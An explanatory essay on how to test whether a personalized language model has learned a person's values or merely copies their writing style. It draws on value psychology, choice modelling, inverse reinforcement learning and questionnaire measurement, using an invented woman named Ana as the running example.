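# How to tell whether a language model has learned a person's values or only their style

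## What style, preferences and values are, and how a model learns about one person

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. Personalization means adapting a model's output to one person using a personal record, which is made up of information such as their old messages, essays, answers to questions and past choices. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists all three chatbots among the commercial products that now keep a memory of the user between conversations.

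Given a good record of a person, a model can write an email that the person's friends would believe came from that person. This is decent evidence that the model has learned how the person writes. It is harder to tell whether the model has also learned what the person cares about, because most everyday messages would read about the same whatever the writer's priorities were.

Ana, an invented person, is the running example. She writes short, joking messages. She has several times turned down a better-paid job in another city to stay near her parents.

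### What a personal record contains

Style is how a person expresses things, including word choice, tone, punctuation, length and format. Ana's jokes and her habit of answering in five words are style.

A preference is a comparison that doesn't include a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a subjective evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". For example, Ana prefers texting to phoning, and her current job to the others on offer.

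A goal is what a person is trying to bring about in a given situation, such as getting through a recruiter's call without giving offence. A value is a lasting priority, such as security or fairness, that guides a person's choices across many situations. People don't always act in line with their values. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who values honesty but still tells a child that Santa Claus is real.

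Research on "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, often runs preferences and values together. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers from this field and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in. (The 79% is rough. On that question the paper's own annotators agreed with one another only about three quarters of the time.)

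Preferences can partly stand in for values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about all of these. But *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that choices also reflect impulse, addiction, passing fads and social pressure. If someone puts career before relationships, an observer can't tell from that choice alone whether ambition or pressure from other people drove it.

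Ana's case is the reverse, because several different motives would produce the same record of refusals. She might stay because she cares how her parents are doing, because they would make her life miserable if she left, or because moving frightens her.

### Values as priorities that conflict

Much of the work on models and personal values uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's account of values. Schwartz (2022) lists six features that all values share. Values are beliefs tied to emotion, refer to goals that motivate action, hold across situations, and serve as standards for judging people and events. Each person also ranks their values by importance, and the relative importance of competing values guides what the person does.

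How a person ranks their values matters most to an evaluator. Nearly everybody will agree that family is important and that money is useful, so a model that attributes both opinions to Ana has learned very little about her. Her priorities show when she has to choose between family and money. Schwartz similarly notes that people rarely think about their values in everyday decisions until an action has conflicting implications for things they cherish.

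The theory names ten broad values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motivation and opposite values tend to conflict. *Basic Human Values* reports support for this structure from samples in 67 nations. In the same paper, Schwartz explains that pursuing achievement (personal success by social standards) is likely to obstruct benevolence (the welfare of the people one is close to). Ana's job offers involve roughly this conflict. A later version of the theory divides the ten values into nineteen, and questionnaires built on it score a person on each.

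Ana's possible motives also have names in the scheme. Concern for her parents' welfare is benevolence. Staying to avoid their anger is closer to conformity. Schwartz separates the two because, although both promote cooperative relations, people motivated by conformity cooperate to avoid bad outcomes for themselves. Fear of moving belongs under security.

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a different distinction, between what people want and what they want to want. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain his terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A person has a second-order volition when they also want that desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt describes a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug. The doctor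 has a second-order desire without the volition. Frankfurt also describes an unwilling addict, who takes the drug but wants not to want it. A record of the addict's purchases would show that he consistently chooses the drug, but not that he wishes he didn't want it.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models pick up deep values or shallow preferences, and uses Frankfurt's distinction to separate the two. Deep values, such as loyalty or justice, are things people want to want on reflection, while shallow preferences, such as liking one accent more than another, are things they simply have.

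Frankfurt's and Schwartz's accounts don't fit together perfectly. A person could rank power near the top, act on it for decades and wish they cared about it less. Schwartz would count power among that person's leading values, but Frankfurt would ask whether the person endorses caring about it. Behaviour alone is poor evidence of whether they do. We can stipulate the answer for Ana, who is invented, but we would have to find it out for a real person. Ana stays because she cares how her parents are doing, and she is glad that she cares.

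### Ways of fitting a model to a person

The simplest method is to put examples in the prompt, the text a model receives along with a request. The prompt might contain twenty of Ana's messages, followed by the message that needs a reply. The model itself doesn't change; it continues the pattern in the prompt. That pattern may be mostly her style, because all twenty messages are short and funny and perhaps only one mentions her parents.

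A written profile replaces the raw messages with a summary. *When Personalization Misleads*, a 2026 paper, describes the usual procedure, in which a language model compresses a long history into a short description of the user that goes into the prompt. Some versions work through the history in segments and revise the summary as they go. What the model can learn about the user then depends on what the summary keeps. "Ana is informal and funny" is a fair description of her, but a model that gets only this line cannot recover the job offers.

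With retrieval, software searches the record for texts relevant to the current request and adds only those to the prompt. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that the selection can change with each request and that developers can tune the search according to the quality of the resulting replies. On LaMP, a standard test of personalization, models did better with retrieval from users' histories than without it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the quality of the search limits the method. The search usually selects texts that are similar in meaning to the request, but Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE-Bench*, object that the most revealing evidence may not resemble the request. If Ana asks about a job in another city, the most useful text in her record could be a message about driving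 her father to the hospital.

Fine-tuning goes further by changing the model's internal parameters. Developers continue training the model on the person's own texts so that it produces text more like theirs. This trains the model to imitate wording, so it probably learns style first. Jiang and colleagues tested several personalization methods on 3,504 personas with 12,239 dialogues. In one task, the model had to infer a user's personality from chats about work and hobbies, then offer emotional support suited to that personality. Standard personal fine-tuning mostly reinforced surface correlations. Language models generated the personas and dialogues, so the result may not fully carry over to real people. Still, Wu and colleagues illustrate a similar failure, in which a fine-tuned model picked up a user's emojis but missed the point of the user's reply.

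Preference training uses pairs of responses and pushes the model towards the one the person prefers. *Reflections and New Directions* lists the method's problems: it needs a lot of data from a single person, the model can learn accidental features of that data, and it takes far more computing than prompting or retrieval. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, avoid the need for so much data from one person by training on values instead of on people. In each pair, one response strongly expresses one of Schwartz's values and the other does not, and a questionnaire supplies the user's priorities. This can work well, but their model is given the user's values, whereas a model with only Ana's messages has to infer them.

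### Three models of Ana

Suppose three developers each fit a model to Ana's record, and the results differ in what they have picked up.

The style-copying model makes jokes like hers. When asked about a job offer, it writes in her rhythm but gives the same answer it would have given anyone.

The typical-answers model responds as most people of Ana's age and background would. Developers sometimes build this in on purpose: when a person's record is thin, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping* mentions, records from other users can fill the gap. Background is informative, too. In *Basic Human Values* Schwartz expects people in middle adulthood, with families and jobs to preserve, to put more weight on security, conformity and tradition and less on stimulation and achievement. A model could get a good deal right about someone from a birth date. (Models are not uniformly good even at this. In *Personalization,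 Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), naming a person's country moved models' answers, but not always towards the answers that people in that country gave to the World Values Survey.)

The learned-values model weighs family above salary, because Ana does.

A friend asks whether Ana is free on Sunday. All three models reply that she is having lunch at her parents' and joke that she will need rolling home afterwards. The style-copying model has seen that joke a dozen times. The typical-answers model has learned that people like Ana often see their families at weekends. Only the learned-values model gives the reply for the right reason, but a reader can't tell that from the reply.

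Even a job offer may not distinguish these models. If most people of Ana's background would also decline, the typical-answers model correctly answers no for her. The style-copying model may also answer no if her past refusals all opened with the same quip and that quip usually comes before a no. Real models will rarely fit just one type. A model can copy Ana's tone, rely on averages where her record has little information and partly capture her priorities at the same time.

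If Ana only wants help with birthday messages, the style-copying model may be the best of the three. Her values matter more if she wants advice. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) gives "should I actually break up with my partner?" as an example of what people now ask chatbots. Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found a conflict between values in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

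An adviser that doesn't know a person's priorities can still push them toward some values over others. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) opens with a case close to Ana's, involving a better-paid job in another city and a partner who prefers the present one. In its experiment, 200 American adults wrote advice for people with real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with a chatbot instructed not to recommend anything; the rest read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. The chatbot group then gave values that serve personal interests 0.31 to 0.43 points more weight on the questionnaire's scale than the readers did. The shift had largely gone by the next task, and participants were advising strangers rather than deciding for themselves, so this is weak evidence that a chatbot could talk Ana into moving. But people make some decisions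 within minutes of asking for advice, and a shift toward personal interests would push Ana in the wrong direction.

The stakes are even higher when a model acts on a person's behalf. Ashkinaze and colleagues imagine a healthcare assistant whose user keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that learns only to choose family doctors will book some who don't explain treatments and steer the user away from specialists who do. Ana could have the same problem with an assistant that answers recruiters for her. She would notice a joke that fell flat, but she might never hear about the part-time post ten minutes from her parents' house that the assistant turned down, in her voice, because she always turns recruiters down.

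### Construct validity

An evaluator of these models has to say what the scores measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what people claim it measures. For example, if children take a spelling test by dictation in a noisy room, their scores may measure how well they hear.

The term comes from psychology, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out how to reason about qualities that nobody can observe directly. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Using the scores only to predict sweating needs no further justification. But if somebody claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, another possible explanation is that it measures academic ambition, and that ambitious students sweat when they fail. The two explanations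 lead to different predictions about other situations, such as a threat to the students' money instead of their grades. If the scores turn out to be almost unrelated to vocational aims or social class, the ambition explanation becomes much less plausible.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Only 53% of the articles describing these benchmarks offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

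For Ana, the score might be the share of a model's messages that her friends accept as hers. A score of 90% would show that the model usually passes for Ana among her friends, but it would be almost no evidence that the model has learned her values, because a model could get the same score by copying her style or by giving typical answers with a few jokes added.

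## Stating the claim so that style copying and value learning predict different things

"The model has learned Ana's values" is too vague to test. An evaluator needs a version that could turn out to be false, which requires a situation where a model that has learned her values would answer differently from one that has only copied her style. Ana's record may not contain such a situation.

Suppose Ana has an assistant that drafts two replies to every message, and she picks which one to send. One draft protects her time with her parents and the other puts work first. The assistant always writes the family draft in a light, joking tone and the work draft in a formal one. She picks the family draft 88% of the time. She could be picking it for what it commits her to or for how it sounds.

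### A choice model with two weights

*Experimental Analysis of Choice* (Carson, Louviere and colleagues, 1994) describes a standard way market researchers model choices like these. Each option has a utility with a systematic part, which depends on the option's attributes, and a random part. People pick the option with the highest utility, so with two options, the probability of picking one depends on the difference between their utilities. AI developers use the same kind of equation to train reward models, which score a chatbot's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. AI researchers usually call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*).

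With one attribute for value and one for style, the equation for Ana is:

P(choose A) = σ(b_v·Δv + b_s·Δs)

Δv is how much more option A serves the value than option B does. Δs is how much more closely option A matches the style she usually picks than option B does. The weights b_v and b_s measure how strongly each difference affects her choice. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.50, σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−2) is 0.12.

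Each difference is 1 if A has more of the attribute and −1 if B does. In Ana's record the family draft is always the jokey one, so Δv and Δs are always equal. If we write Δ for both, the equation becomes P = σ((b_v + b_s)·Δ), and the two weights appear only as a sum. Ana's rate of 88% implies a sum of about 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits her record equally well, and ten thousand more choices of the same kind would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

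In a crossed choice, one option matches her values and the other matches her style, so value learning and style copying predict different choices. Suppose option A is a formal draft that keeps Sunday free for her parents, and option B is a jokey draft that gives Sunday to work. Then Δv is 1 and Δs is −1, so P = σ(b_v − b_s).

| Weights (b_v, b_s) | Picks the family draft in the record | Picks the family draft in the crossed choice |
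|---|---|---|
| (2, 0): only the value matters | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (0, 2): only the style matters | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| (1, 1): both matter equally | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The record gives the sum of the two weights and crossed choices give their difference, so together they determine each weight. If Ana picked the family draft in 73% of crossed choices, the difference would be about 1, which makes b_v 1.5 and b_s 0.5.

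An evaluator can fit the same equation to a language model's predictions of what Ana will pick. A model with weights (0, 2) would predict the recorded choices of a person with weights (2, 0) well but get most crossed choices wrong. Ashkinaze and colleagues built their benchmark around choices of this kind.

When the record doesn't determine the split, the result depends on the learning method. For example, software that penalises large weights would produce (1, 1), because that pair has the smallest sum of squares among pairs that add up to 2. The equal split would then reflect the penalty rather than anything about Ana.

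The weights can also be interpreted only relative to how erratic the person's choices are. Helveston, Feit and Michalek (2018), in *Pooling stated and revealed preference data in the presence of RP endogeneity*, point out that infinitely many combinations of weights and random noise give the same choice probabilities. Someone with weights (4, 0) might care no more about family than someone with (2, 0), but choose more consistently.

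### When value and style are partly correlated

In real records, value and style will usually favor the same draft in most choices, but not all. Suppose Ana's record has 100 choices and the correlation between Δv and Δs is 0.9. If each score is 1 and −1 equally often, 95 of those choices are aligned and only five are crossed. All the evidence about the difference between the weights comes from those five. If she picked the family draft in four of them, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate of picking it in crossed choices would run from about 28% to 99%, so style could still matter more to her than family.

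A correlation of r multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by roughly 1/(1 − r²), which is 1.6 at r = 0.6 and 5.3 at r = 0.9.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much a reward model is harmed when two qualities are correlated in its training data. They used UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They simulated a rater who weights truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, then trained reward models on comparisons with different degrees of correlation between the two.

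| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new comparisons of the same kind | Accuracy where the qualities are negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An evaluator who tested only on familiar comparisons would see accuracy drop by less than two points and conclude that little was wrong. The correlation explains only part of the gap between the columns, which is nearly five points even at zero correlation. Across UltraFeedback as a whole the correlation is 0.63, so ordinary data can have this problem by accident. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, a 2022 paper, reports a related problem with irrelevant "distractor" features. Agents trained on the resulting rewards ended up in situations much less like those the rewards were learned from.

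Another difficulty is that people partly choose what goes into their own records. Ana probably talks about her parents mostly with friends, and probably jokes mostly with friends. Value and style would then be correlated in her messages even if neither influenced the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated an extreme version with two groups of raters, one judging chatbot responses for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. When each group rated only its own type of request, all three reward models had just under 55% accuracy on the other type, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose as the researchers mixed the requests.

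Economists have the same problem with sales data. Larger cars tend to cost more, so it's hard to tell from purchases alone how much buyers care about size and how much about price. Missing attributes make the problem worse. Helveston and colleagues explain that a car's styling matters to buyers but is hard to code, and that leaving it out can make the other weights wrong if styling is correlated with the other attributes. Fear of moving could cause the same error in Ana's case. If every job that would take her away from her parents also meant moving house, a model with no term for that fear would include its effect in the weight on family.

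Researchers can get around the lack of variation in market data by offering people combinations that the market doesn't, such as a cheap electric car with a 500-mile range. Carson and colleagues give this lack of variation as one of the principal reasons for running choice experiments. They also warn against including options that beat their rivals on every attribute, because researchers learn nothing about trade-offs when someone chooses one. If Ana likes both jokes and time with her parents, every choice in her record is of this kind. Designed choices are hypothetical, though, and people may choose differently when they have to live with the result.

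### Inferring aims from behaviour

The equation assumes that Ana picks what she wants, apart from random slips. Without that assumption, the ambiguity gets much worse.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program gets a reward function, which scores outcomes, and learns behaviour that scores well. The inverse problem starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity is harmless. It arises because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves behaviour unchanged. Experimental ambiguity arises when two really different reward functions both fit the behaviour seen so far, as with Ana's drafts.

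Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a further ambiguity. They model a person as a reward function R (what the person wants) and a planner p (how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake). An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, such as one that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

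Several such pairs fit Ana's job refusals:

- She wants to be near her parents and acts sensibly.
- She wants to be far from her parents and gets every decision exactly the wrong way round.
- She wants nothing in particular and turns jobs down by reflex.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Turning the sensible Ana into the perverse one takes a minus sign on the reward and another in the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. The reflex explanation may even be shorter than the sensible one, because it only has to reproduce the behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to specify which mistakes a person makes and how large they are. For instance, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security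 numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The argument has some weaknesses. It relies on a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has fully defined, and its claim that realistic explanations are complicated is a conjecture with qualitative support. But the problem with the minus signs is hard to avoid, and crossed choices don't solve it, because the sensible Ana and the perverse Ana behave identically in every situation.

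This hardly matters if the evaluator claims only that a model predicts Ana's choices, including crossed ones, since all these pairs predict the same choices. It matters a lot if the evaluator claims that the model has learned what Ana would want an assistant to do for her. Suppose she forgets her father's birthday three years in a row. A model that treats everything she does as intended would infer that she doesn't care about his birthday, and an assistant built on it might never remind her. The equation with σ has the same weakness, because it allows only for random mistakes and would count a repeated mistake as a preference.

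### Assumptions, varied situations and stated reasons

People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as acting roughly sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think a small set of them might be enough to solve the problem. Nobody who knows Ana would seriously consider the perverse explanation, and an evaluator can reasonably rule it out too.

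In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that most methods for inferring rewards from behaviour assume people are neutral about risk and discount the future at a constant rate, although much behavioural science research suggests otherwise. They cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them. An evaluator should therefore say which mistakes the analysis allows for.

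Observing behaviour in varied situations helps with the experimental kind of ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that one task is never enough, because infinitely many reward functions would produce the same behaviour in it. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely design the environments needs only a few to recover the reward function, up to the harmless kind of ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, in some settings, observing two agents who have the same rewards but discount the future differently determines the reward up to a constant. Both results assume that the agents act optimally, which Ana doesn't, and no second person has exactly her rewards.

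Varied situations also help less if a person's priorities change between them. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to rank the values behind their answers to concrete questions. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law, rights and social justice, but gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity on personal life choices. These are group averages, but if individuals shift in the same way, a model could be right about Ana's priorities at work and wrong about them at home.

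*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) concludes, more optimistically, that the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself, with well-calibrated uncertainty, if the utility model is rich enough. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because a utility model is an assumption about how people choose. The paper studies social preferences, which researchers usually measure with games whose payoffs they control, whereas nobody designed Ana's inbox to separate her motives.

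The evaluator can also ask for reasons. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest collecting people's reasons along with their preferences, since a record of choices doesn't show what people were trying to achieve. Yao and colleagues had participants rank their values and then write an answer guided by the ranking. A language model judged the answers consistent with the ranked values in 95.3% of cases. The figure fell to 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values, so the order carries some information, but most answers were also judged consistent with the wrong order.

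### Reasons that fit an action

A reason can fit an action without being why the person did it. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who orders orange juice and says they were thirsty, though thirst would explain ordering water at least as well.

People can also reach the same answer from different values. In Yao and colleagues' data, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore prioritised accurate information, while the one from China emphasised public safety and social order. They might well disagree about a true report that was likely to cause panic.

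Preferences between chatbot responses are even weaker evidence of values. Yao and colleagues analysed the comments that users wrote to explain their preferences in PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations, looking only at conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% mentioned factual accuracy. The share mentioning values was 10.4% even among the quarter of response pairs that differed most in values. People don't mention everything that influences them, so values may matter more than these figures suggest. But a model trained on such preferences will probably learn much more about helpfulness than about values.

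In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) tried to use language models to fill in the missing reasons. They gave a model a question and two responses, then asked it to describe a user who would prefer a particular response. In one example, the question is whether brownies would be okay for a school cake drive. One response says yes, and the other adds that the brownies may need individual packaging. For the first response, the model described a user who values simplicity and likes direct answers. For the second, it described a practical user who wants logistical details.

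To check the descriptions, the researchers showed each one to GPT-4o and asked which response such a user would prefer. For descriptions written by Llama-3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended response 91% of the time. This is good evidence that the descriptions could explain the choices, but almost no evidence that they were the original raters' reasons, because the check didn't compare them with what the raters were thinking.

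The same model was only about six points less accurate at explaining the responses that the raters had rejected, so it could usually find a plausible reason for either choice. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations aren't causal, and suggest asking raters directly in specialised, subjective areas. Many of the descriptions are also about style. In one set of advice questions, "meticulous" was typical of descriptions for chosen responses and "to-the-point" of descriptions for rejected ones.

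The descriptions can still be useful for training. Ten computer science students wrote down their needs and rated how well two models tailored responses to them. They rated the model trained on such descriptions higher than the one trained without them. But the students stated their needs, so the model didn't have to infer them.

The method is most useful to an evaluator as a source of hypotheses. A model could generate two explanations for why Ana turns down jobs, that she cares about her parents or that moving frightens her. The evaluator could look for a choice that distinguishes the two explanations, such as a job in another city that comes with a home for her parents next door. That offer would remove concern for her parents as a reason to refuse while leaving her fear of moving.

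### What each explanation predicts

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a component inferred from people's preferences can predict their comparisons well without corresponding to a stable value. It recommends checking whether the component carries over to new questions and whether it predicts better than simple descriptors or a few earlier answers.

The second check matters for the typical-answers model of Ana. This model adds a third term to the equation, b_g·Δg, where Δg is how much more popular option A is than option B among people of her background. If Ana always makes the popular choice, the evaluator can't separate the weight b_g from the other two weights, and needs choices where she departs from her group.

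A testable version of the claim is that the model's predictions about Ana change when the value at stake changes, even if the style stays the same, but not when only the style changes. The predictions should also change if her record is replaced with someone else's.

Take a better-paid job in another city, with a jokey reply that declines and a formal reply that accepts. Suppose most people of Ana's background would decline too. All three models pick the jokey refusal. The evaluator then makes one change at a time:

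- Changed style: the refusal is now formal and the acceptance is jokey.
- Changed value: the job is now a part-time post ten minutes from her parents, with a pay cut that most people like her would refuse. Both replies are jokey.
- New domain: Ana has a bonus to spend, on a holiday (the popular choice) or on repairing her parents' bathroom. Both options are in the same style.
- Another person's record: the model gets the record of Ben, who has Ana's background and sense of humour but takes the better-paid job wherever it is. The question is the original one.

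The new-domain prediction is the least certain, because Ana might weigh family differently when the question is about money. If all three explanations are partly true of a model, its results should fall between their predictions, so the evaluator needs many examples of each change.

| Explanation | Changed style | Changed value | New domain | Another person's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style-copying | Accepts, because that reply is now the jokey one | No clear preference | No clear preference | Still declines, because that reply is the jokey one |
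| Typical answers | Still declines | Declines because of the pay cut | Holiday | Still declines |
| Learned values | Still declines | Accepts | Bathroom | Accepts, as Ben would |

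## Measuring the person's values so that there is something to compare with

Ana is invented, so we can choose her values. With a real person, an evaluator has to measure them before testing any model. The obvious things to measure are the person's answers to a values questionnaire, their actual choices, and what they endorse after thinking it over, but these won't always agree.

### Three candidate standards

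A questionnaire is the easiest way to measure a person's values. The one most researchers use takes about four to eight minutes and gives a score for every value, including those that never come up in the person's record. But it measures general priorities, and Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, notes that people's priorities in a particular situation may vary around their general ones. Researchers can reword the instructions to cover only work or only family. The questionnaire also relies on self-report, and some people will describe themselves too favorably.

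Scores on values questionnaires are often only weakly related to behaviour. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents a 21-item version of one such questionnaire that the European Social Survey gave to 54,673 people in 29 countries. How highly people ranked benevolence correlated at only 0.06 with how often they had done voluntary or charitable work in the past year, and for universalism the correlation was 0.04. *Values in Words* (2015) likewise describes the links between popular value measures and everyday behaviour as tenuous.

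These figures don't show that the questionnaire is wrong, because whether people volunteer also depends on their free time, their health and whether anyone asked them to. The link may be stronger for bigger decisions. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) reports that economics students in Israel gave power an average score of 3.54 on a six-point scale, while humanities students gave it 2.66. But there were only 83 students, and studying economics could have changed what they valued.

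Actual choices have the advantage that people give something up to make them, as Ana gave up money to stay near her parents. But several motives can lead to the same choice, and a repeated mistake looks like a preference. Choices also don't show what a person would do with an option they never had, such as a job offer from another city.

Endorsement after reflection comes closest to Frankfurt's idea of what people want to want. An evaluator could show Ana her questionnaire answers and past decisions, give her a few days, and ask which she stands by. This would resolve the problem of the forgotten birthdays, since Ana would presumably say she wants to remember them. The procedure is slow, so it can cover only a few decisions per person. Its result may depend on who leads the reflection, since even a short conversation with a chatbot can temporarily shift the weight people give to different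 values. People can also sincerely endorse a value they rarely act on.

### Answers that people construct when asked

All three standards seem to assume that the person's priorities exist before anyone asks about them. Many psychologists and behavioural economists think that people often have no ready-made preference, and partly construct one from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, if people in the experiment with social security numbers had arrived with a fixed price for the chocolate, an irrelevant number shouldn't have changed what they would pay.

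The choice of survey items also affects the result. Schwartz discusses a short survey that classifies people as materialist or post-materialist by the goals they choose for their country. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produces more materialists when unemployment is high, and the prices item produces more when inflation is high. The respondents' deeper priorities probably didn't differ that much between the two lists.

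People give fairly similar answers to values questionnaires weeks apart, so their broad priorities are probably fairly stable. But they probably work out how those priorities apply to an unfamiliar trade-off only when they face it. Ana, for example, knows that she cares about her parents, but she may have no idea how many Sundays a month with them she would give up for a promotion until her boss offers her one.

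An evaluator should ask the person about each specific trade-off more than once, in different words. If the person's answer changes, the evaluator should record it as "undecided". A model that gives each option about even odds is then more accurate than one that confidently matches the person's first answer.

### When the standards disagree

Suppose Ana ranks care for nature among her top values on a questionnaire but takes three long flights a year. She may have answered carelessly, so the evaluator can repeat the questionnaire. She may also have a good reason to fly. If her brother lives on another continent, the flights suggest that she puts family above nature, though she may still care a lot about nature. If neither explanation fits, the evaluator can show her the mismatch and ask how she would explain it.

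Sometimes different measures of a person's values will still give different results, and the right standard then depends on the claim being tested. To test whether a model predicts what a person will do, an evaluator should compare its predictions with the person's choices, including the ones they regret. To test whether an assistant can act on what the person cares about, the evaluator should use what the person endorses on reflection. Questionnaires are the practical option when an evaluator needs comparable scores for hundreds of people, though ideally the evaluator would also use the slower methods on a few dozen of them as a check.

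The evaluator should not average the three standards, because a model that matched Ana's behaviour perfectly and a model that matched her ideals perfectly could get the same middling score, although they would give her very different advice about flying. The evaluator should also choose the standard before seeing any results, because afterwards it's too easy to pick whichever one makes the model look good.

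### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the current version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values in the later version of his theory. Each item is a sentence about an imaginary person, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", which measures conformity. Respondents rate how much this person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Only two of the six options express dissimilarity, because people tend to regard most values as desirable and researchers need finer distinctions between degrees of similarity.

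The items never use the word "values". The method assumes that people who have never put their values into words can still recognise them in somebody else. Respondents compare the imaginary person with themselves, not the other way round, because this keeps their attention on the one goal in the sentence. If they started from themselves, they might think of irrelevant traits.

Scoring takes two steps. The evaluator first averages the three answers for each value, then subtracts the person's average across all 57 items. Here is the calculation for achievement, with invented answers from Ana and from Ben, who takes the better-paid job wherever it is:

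| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the three achievement items | 5, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 4 |
| Average for achievement | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Average across all 57 items | 4.90 | 3.60 |
| Centred score | −0.23 | +0.73 |

Ana's raw score for achievement is higher than Ben's, but only because she gives high ratings to nearly everything. Achievement is slightly below average among her values and well above average among his. Subtracting each person's average rating from their scores, which researchers call centring, corrects for such rating habits.

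When scores are centred, raising one value means the others have to go down, so we can't use the scores to distinguish a person who cares intensely about everything from one who cares mildly about everything. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* mentions recent criticism of centring and repeats its tests with uncentred scores as a check. Centring doesn't change the order of one person's values, because it subtracts the same number from all of them.

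Many people's value profiles also look rather alike. Across Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 groups, the median of the groups' average centred scores was 0.79 for caring about people close to you and −1.40 for power over other people. A model that has no information about Ana could predict that she puts caring near the top and power near the bottom, and would probably be right. The typical-answers model will therefore do well on any test that only compares a predicted profile with hers. An evaluator should calculate how closely the average profile matches Ana's and give a model credit only for a closer match.

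### Test-retest reliability

Test-retest reliability is how closely people's answers match the answers they give to the same questions later. Researchers usually report it as a correlation, where 1 means that people kept exactly the same relative positions. For an older version of the questionnaire, Schwartz reports reliabilities from 0.66 for self-direction to 0.88 for security among students in Israel who answered it twice in two weeks. Among students in Germany, who answered six weeks apart, they ranged from 0.62 for benevolence to 0.82 for achievement. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* cites lower averages from other studies, 0.65 for Schwartz's earlier survey and 0.64 for his ten values.

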